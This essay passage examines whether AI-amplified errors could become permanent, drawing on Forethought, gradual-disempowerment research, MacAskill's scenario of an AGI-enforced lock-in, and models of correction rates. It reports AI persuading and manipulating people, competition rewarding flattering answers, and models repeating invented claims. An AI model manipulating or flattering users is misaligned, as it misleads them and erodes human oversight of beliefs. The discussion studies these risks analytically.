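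Someone who says "I don't know" doesn't pass on an error and may look for a better source, so δ in Bos and Bosi's model would fall if people lost this habit. With α = 1.8, half of all information from AI and no filter, errors die out only if δ is above about 28.6%, so a drop from 30% to 28% would make them grow. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small change in checking could matter in a society close to the threshold.

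The experiments don't show that δ has fallen in everyday life. The researchers chose questions that the AI, a relatively weak model called Step 3.5 Flash, would get wrong, and stronger models often correctly answered most of the film questions they were given. It is sensible to follow advice that is usually right, and people who do so may make fewer mistakes overall. A more realistic test would use advice that is right nine times out of ten and measure how often people hold back when it is wrong. If they hardly ever did, better AI would produce fewer errors, but people would catch a smaller share of those that remained.

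## Whether an uncorrected error could become permanent

In Bos and Bosi's model, people can stop even a fast-growing error by checking more. In reality they might lose that option, because an error could weaken the people and institutions that would have noticed it, or lead someone to make an irreversible decision.

### An argument in four steps

The research organisation Forethought sets out this worry in *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly* (2026). It argues that good epistemics (ways of finding out what is true) reinforces itself, because people who have reliable information and reason well can more easily recognise what would improve both. Bad epistemics reinforces itself too. AI speeds up the process in either direction, so the starting direction matters a great deal. People may soon have to decide how to manage AI systems with harmful goals and whether to give AI systems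 rights. If their beliefs are badly distorted when they decide, they may be unable to undo the result.

Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as good forms of self-reinforcement, and cults as a bad form. Cults often make members cut contact with relatives who question the group, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. In such groups, a correction from outside can strengthen the error. But most cults stay small, so they are better evidence that a closed group can preserve an error than that an open society would.

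AI could remove some obstacles that used to slow this process. Propaganda has always needed willing helpers, and the more it distorts, the more opposition it provokes and the fewer people want to help. AI systems can do the helpers' work. Automation could also help people form accurate beliefs, which takes effort they tend not to make while everything is going well. Early AI products shape what users expect and what they will pay for later.

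However, when people can't trust what they read, they invent new ways of checking it. Forethought expects such reactions to stop the process at some point, since people aren't infinitely suggestible and can often compare a claim with reality or with what people in other countries say. The danger is that people adapt "at human speed" and do so too late. In one of Forethought's scenarios, colleagues withdraw into similar AI-filtered versions of the news, and their employer ends up with a distorted picture of the world without adopting a harmful tool. In another, people browse with software that traces sources and highlights manipulative wording. Politicians learn to use subtler language, but the software still helps because provenance records are hard to fake. Forethought says it has not explored this question deeply.

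An error can become permanent even if correction never becomes impossible. Imagine an error that people would correct after five years on average, a rate of 0.2 corrections a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the error survives for 50 years is about 1 in 22,000. But if the error gradually weakens the people who could correct it, the rate falls. If it halves every T years, the expected number of corrections over all future time is

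0.2 × T/ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The chance that no correction ever comes is e raised to minus this number.

| Time in which the rate of correction halves | Expected corrections over all time | Chance that none ever comes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 years | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 10 years | 2.9 | 5.6% |
| 5 years | 1.4 | 24% |
| 2 years | 0.6 | 56% |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured whether a society's ability to correct itself is declining. The calculation still supports Forethought's emphasis on the early years, because if the rate of correction halves every five years, half of the expected corrections come in the first five.

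### When institutions need people less

*AI Epistemic Risks*, a paper by 30 researchers (Yang, Casper et al., 2026), describes three ways AI could cause such a decline. AI can persuade and manipulate people, tempt them to leave their thinking to a machine, and, through feedback loops, narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. The researchers argue that these effects probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking an assistant's answers is easier to mislead, and may repeat a wrong answer in a post that is later used to train another model. The researchers also think AI could improve how people form beliefs more than any earlier tool, though not by default. They urge people to act before the ability to respond has eroded.

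Some experimental evidence supports the second effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working alone. It presents this as evidence for "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people slowly lose influence over society to AI. The trials are stronger evidence than the earlier surveys and interviews, but a trial of individuals can't show that the loss is permanent, or that schools and employers would do nothing about it.

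The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which focuses less on what people believe than on whether their beliefs still affect society. People influence society openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on workers for taxes and on soldiers for defence has a reason to avoid policies that would make them stop cooperating. If AI does most of this work, that reason weakens, even if everybody keeps the right to vote.

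People normally develop resistance to harmful ideas, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that faster cultural change would leave them less time to do so. They also don't expect one part of society to reliably restrain the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and both shape the economy in turn. They think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

Grokipedia's readers were in a similar position during its months-long freeze, when they could still report errors but couldn't get them corrected.

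*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. An interruption could itself act as a correction. If automation put so many people out of work that they could no longer buy what AI companies sell, investment in AI might fall. But this external signal would be very crude, and it might come only after people had lost much of their influence.

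### Decisions that nobody can reverse

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a single dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The power would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, put it in charge of police and military robots, and store copies of the AGI in several places. It could then load an original copy from time to time to check whether the working versions had changed.

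The stored copy would be an excellent check on drift from the constitution, but it would not be independent of the mistakes of the people who wrote the constitution. If they wrongly believed that no digital mind could suffer, the system would faithfully enforce that belief. In the past, mistakes have been corrected when leaders died and their successors thought differently, but the system would remove that source of correction too.

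According to MacAskill, those in power could change their minds and leave such a state, but they might never want to. He adopts a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which a feature of society is "locked in" once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. This makes lock-in a matter of degree.

The scenario depends on technology that doesn't exist yet and on one power gaining control of the world, or at least keeping control of its own territory. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That may be a good reason to avoid the word "forever", but it wouldn't help anyone who lives before then.

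### Quick answers, late answers and no answers

How long an error can last depends on the question it concerns. For some questions, evidence appears quickly whatever people believe. A battery runs down, a program crashes, and even a society that trusted AI completely would still notice a collapsed bridge. Errors about such things can spread widely, but evidence keeps contradicting them.

Other questions take years to answer, and sometimes the answer comes through a disaster. A bank's risk model may look sound until a financial crisis. An AI system that controls a power grid may behave well in every test and fail in the first real emergency. People can get partial answers earlier by running simulations, starting with small trials and studying near misses. But these methods find only the problems that testers think of or that show up on a small scale, and a severe enough failure may leave nobody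 able to use the lesson.

There is no agreed test for ethics or long-range strategy. No measurement settles whether a digital mind is conscious or how much weight future generations deserve. Strategy has observable results, but a government that slows down AI development never sees what would have happened otherwise. An employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed either, but it can hire some of them at random to find out, whereas a government can't repeat the same decade with a different policy.

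Repetition is more dangerous when there is no test, because people have little to go on except arguments and the number of people or systems that accept them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that developers could end up with AI that is highly optimised for the wrong thing and have no way to tell. It says people might, for example, hand over the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat conscious ones.

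### Judging answers that nobody can test

A commenter on Forethought's piece on epistemics thinks the pessimistic scenario has already begun. AI advances fastest where feedback is quick and easy to get, because a developer can have a model attempt a task repeatedly and reward it whenever a program confirms the answer. This works well for mathematics and code, but not for philosophy, long-range strategy or much of economics. It also works well for manipulation, because users react immediately to flattery and plausible arguments. For example, the commenter says AI can't yet reliably judge the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field.

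If this is right, AI will give people powerful technology before it helps them decide how to use that technology. Forethought raised the same concern in an interview with the researcher Wei Dai, asking whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

Another reader replied that language models are behind on metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own thinking, but are improving, and that people are trying several ways to help them catch up. Neither reader offered measurements. The studies of AI in science partly support both. Experts rated an AI reviewer's criticisms of published papers above those of the best human reviewer, so the first reader's example seems to understate how well AI can find flaws. But when AI agents did open-ended research, the scientists who had worked on the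 same questions rejected both results.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions one way to extend training beyond tasks that a program can check. Developers give an AI judge a list of criteria and reward the model for meeting them. This makes feedback easy to obtain but not independent. In Yi and colleagues' analysis of filtered training, a model converged to its verifier's centre. Nobody can measure how far a judge of moral arguments is from the truth.

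The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, putting the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. People already know things that no test confirms, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution didn't select for that kind of knowledge. It apparently came with general intelligence, so AI might acquire it the same way.

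The essay also discusses two more specific plans, one of which is a ladder of evaluators. People can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until some surpassed them. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan fails if a judge at any stage mistakes persuasive reasoning for good reasoning and later judges inherit the mistake. If each of ten stages had a 95% chance of avoiding this, the chance that all ten would avoid it is about 60%.

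The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other plan. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition and others favoring simple theories. They would compare the systems on questions with known answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then use the most accurate to answer the questions that nobody can test.

This would weed out methods that are bad at everything. But two systems could forecast elections equally well and prove the same theorems while one gives weight to the suffering of insects and the other gives it none, and no election result or proof would show which was right about insects. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and suggests trusting answers on which different approaches converge. Convergence is stronger evidence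 when systems have learned independently. Current language models share many errors, so some convergence among them would be likely even if the answer were wrong.

### Reasons for optimism

Competition between AI systems already exposes some errors. Claude didn't repeat the invented hot-dog claim that ChatGPT and Gemini accepted, so anyone who asked all three would have noticed a disagreement. But companies have the strongest reason to fix errors that customers notice and dislike. If customers prefer flattering answers, competition will reward flattery. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns that future systems could be far more persuasive than any human without being reliably truthful. A public debate between two such systems might show only which one argued better.

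Tools that trace sources look more promising, because they address a weakness that the loops share. Forethought imagines software that shows the provenance of any claim and the past accuracy of whoever makes it, along with "community notes for everything". A comment under Forethought's piece argues that finding the truth is mostly clerical work, such as tracing a claim through its sources and recording what it depends on, and that AI can do vastly more of this than people can. In the battery example, a tracing tool could reduce the growth factor by showing that every page with the ten-hour figure goes back to one faulty summary. Marchal and colleagues also call for provenance systems, and want AI systems to make falsifiable claims.

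A trace can end at a bad measurement, and it helps only people who want to look. The same comment suggests that motivation may be the larger problem, since people who feel threatened tend to defend their group instead of checking its claims. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* treats appropriate trust as a separate task from making AI more capable. It proposes, among other things, an independent organisation to evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are, which could discourage both blind trust in bad systems and blanket distrust of good ones.

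Forecasting records provide a more direct check against reality. A forecaster states a probability, which is later compared with the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better, and fluent writing doesn't affect it. On events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, while an overconfident one who says 90% scores 0.25.

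Scores vary by chance, so a short record is weak evidence. These two forecasters would need to answer about 84 separate questions for the gap between their scores to be twice its standard error. That would take a few months if one question were settled every day, but 84 years if one were settled every year. Nobody will ever have 84 independent observations of the arrival of AGI. A good record on short-term questions is still some reason to trust a forecaster's long-term views, but that inference is itself hard to test.

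Societies have also recovered from entrenched error many times. In 1948 the Soviet government banned genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and the ban effectively lasted until the mid-1960s. Soviet genetics recovered partly because geneticists abroad had continued their work, Lysenko's methods had failed to deliver the harvests he promised, and Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected him, fell from power. An AI-enforced regime could prevent such a fall from power, and Forethought fears that AI will make it harder to learn the facts and to reach people outside one's own community.

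Such examples also give too optimistic a picture because people can list only the errors that somebody eventually recognised. The historical record therefore can't show what share of errors nobody ever noticed.

### Whether correction is too slow

AI often changes in months, while institutions take years to respond. On X, AI writers were producing half of all visible Community Notes about eight months after they were first admitted. English Wikipedia introduced speedy deletion for AI-written articles 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Cureus took 16 months to retract the article that cited an invented disease. Figures like these don't establish that it is already too late for correction to catch up.

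Errors need not grow as fast as AI progresses. Newer models can be more accurate, and institutions can use AI to work faster, as AAAI did in peer review. The slowest corrections are also poor evidence of how fast institutions can act when they treat a problem as urgent.

For irreversible decisions, the relevant comparison is between two rates. Let c be the rate at which people correct an error, and h the rate at which someone makes an irreversible decision because of it. If both are constant, the chance that the decision comes first is

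h/(h + c)

With c at 0.2 a year and h at 0.02, this is about 9%. If AI makes such decisions five times as often and correction does not speed up, it rises to 33%. If AI speeds up both equally, it stays at 9%.

Faster institutions can help only up to a point, because c in the formula has a ceiling for questions whose answers take a long time to emerge, and more reviewing capacity can't raise it. AI can shorten the time it takes to read papers, trace sources and draft rules, but it can't measure a year of job performance in less than a year or reveal the effects of a policy on children before they grow up.

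People can reduce h instead. In the fast case, where h is 0.1, halving it lowers the chance of an irreversible mistake from 33% to 20%, as much as doubling c would. A government could postpone a decision about the rights of digital minds, or let a treaty enforced by AI expire after 20 years unless both sides renew it. Waiting has drawbacks, particularly if a rival doesn't wait or if digital minds are already suffering. An expiry date helps only if the people who decide on renewal can still find out what went wrong.
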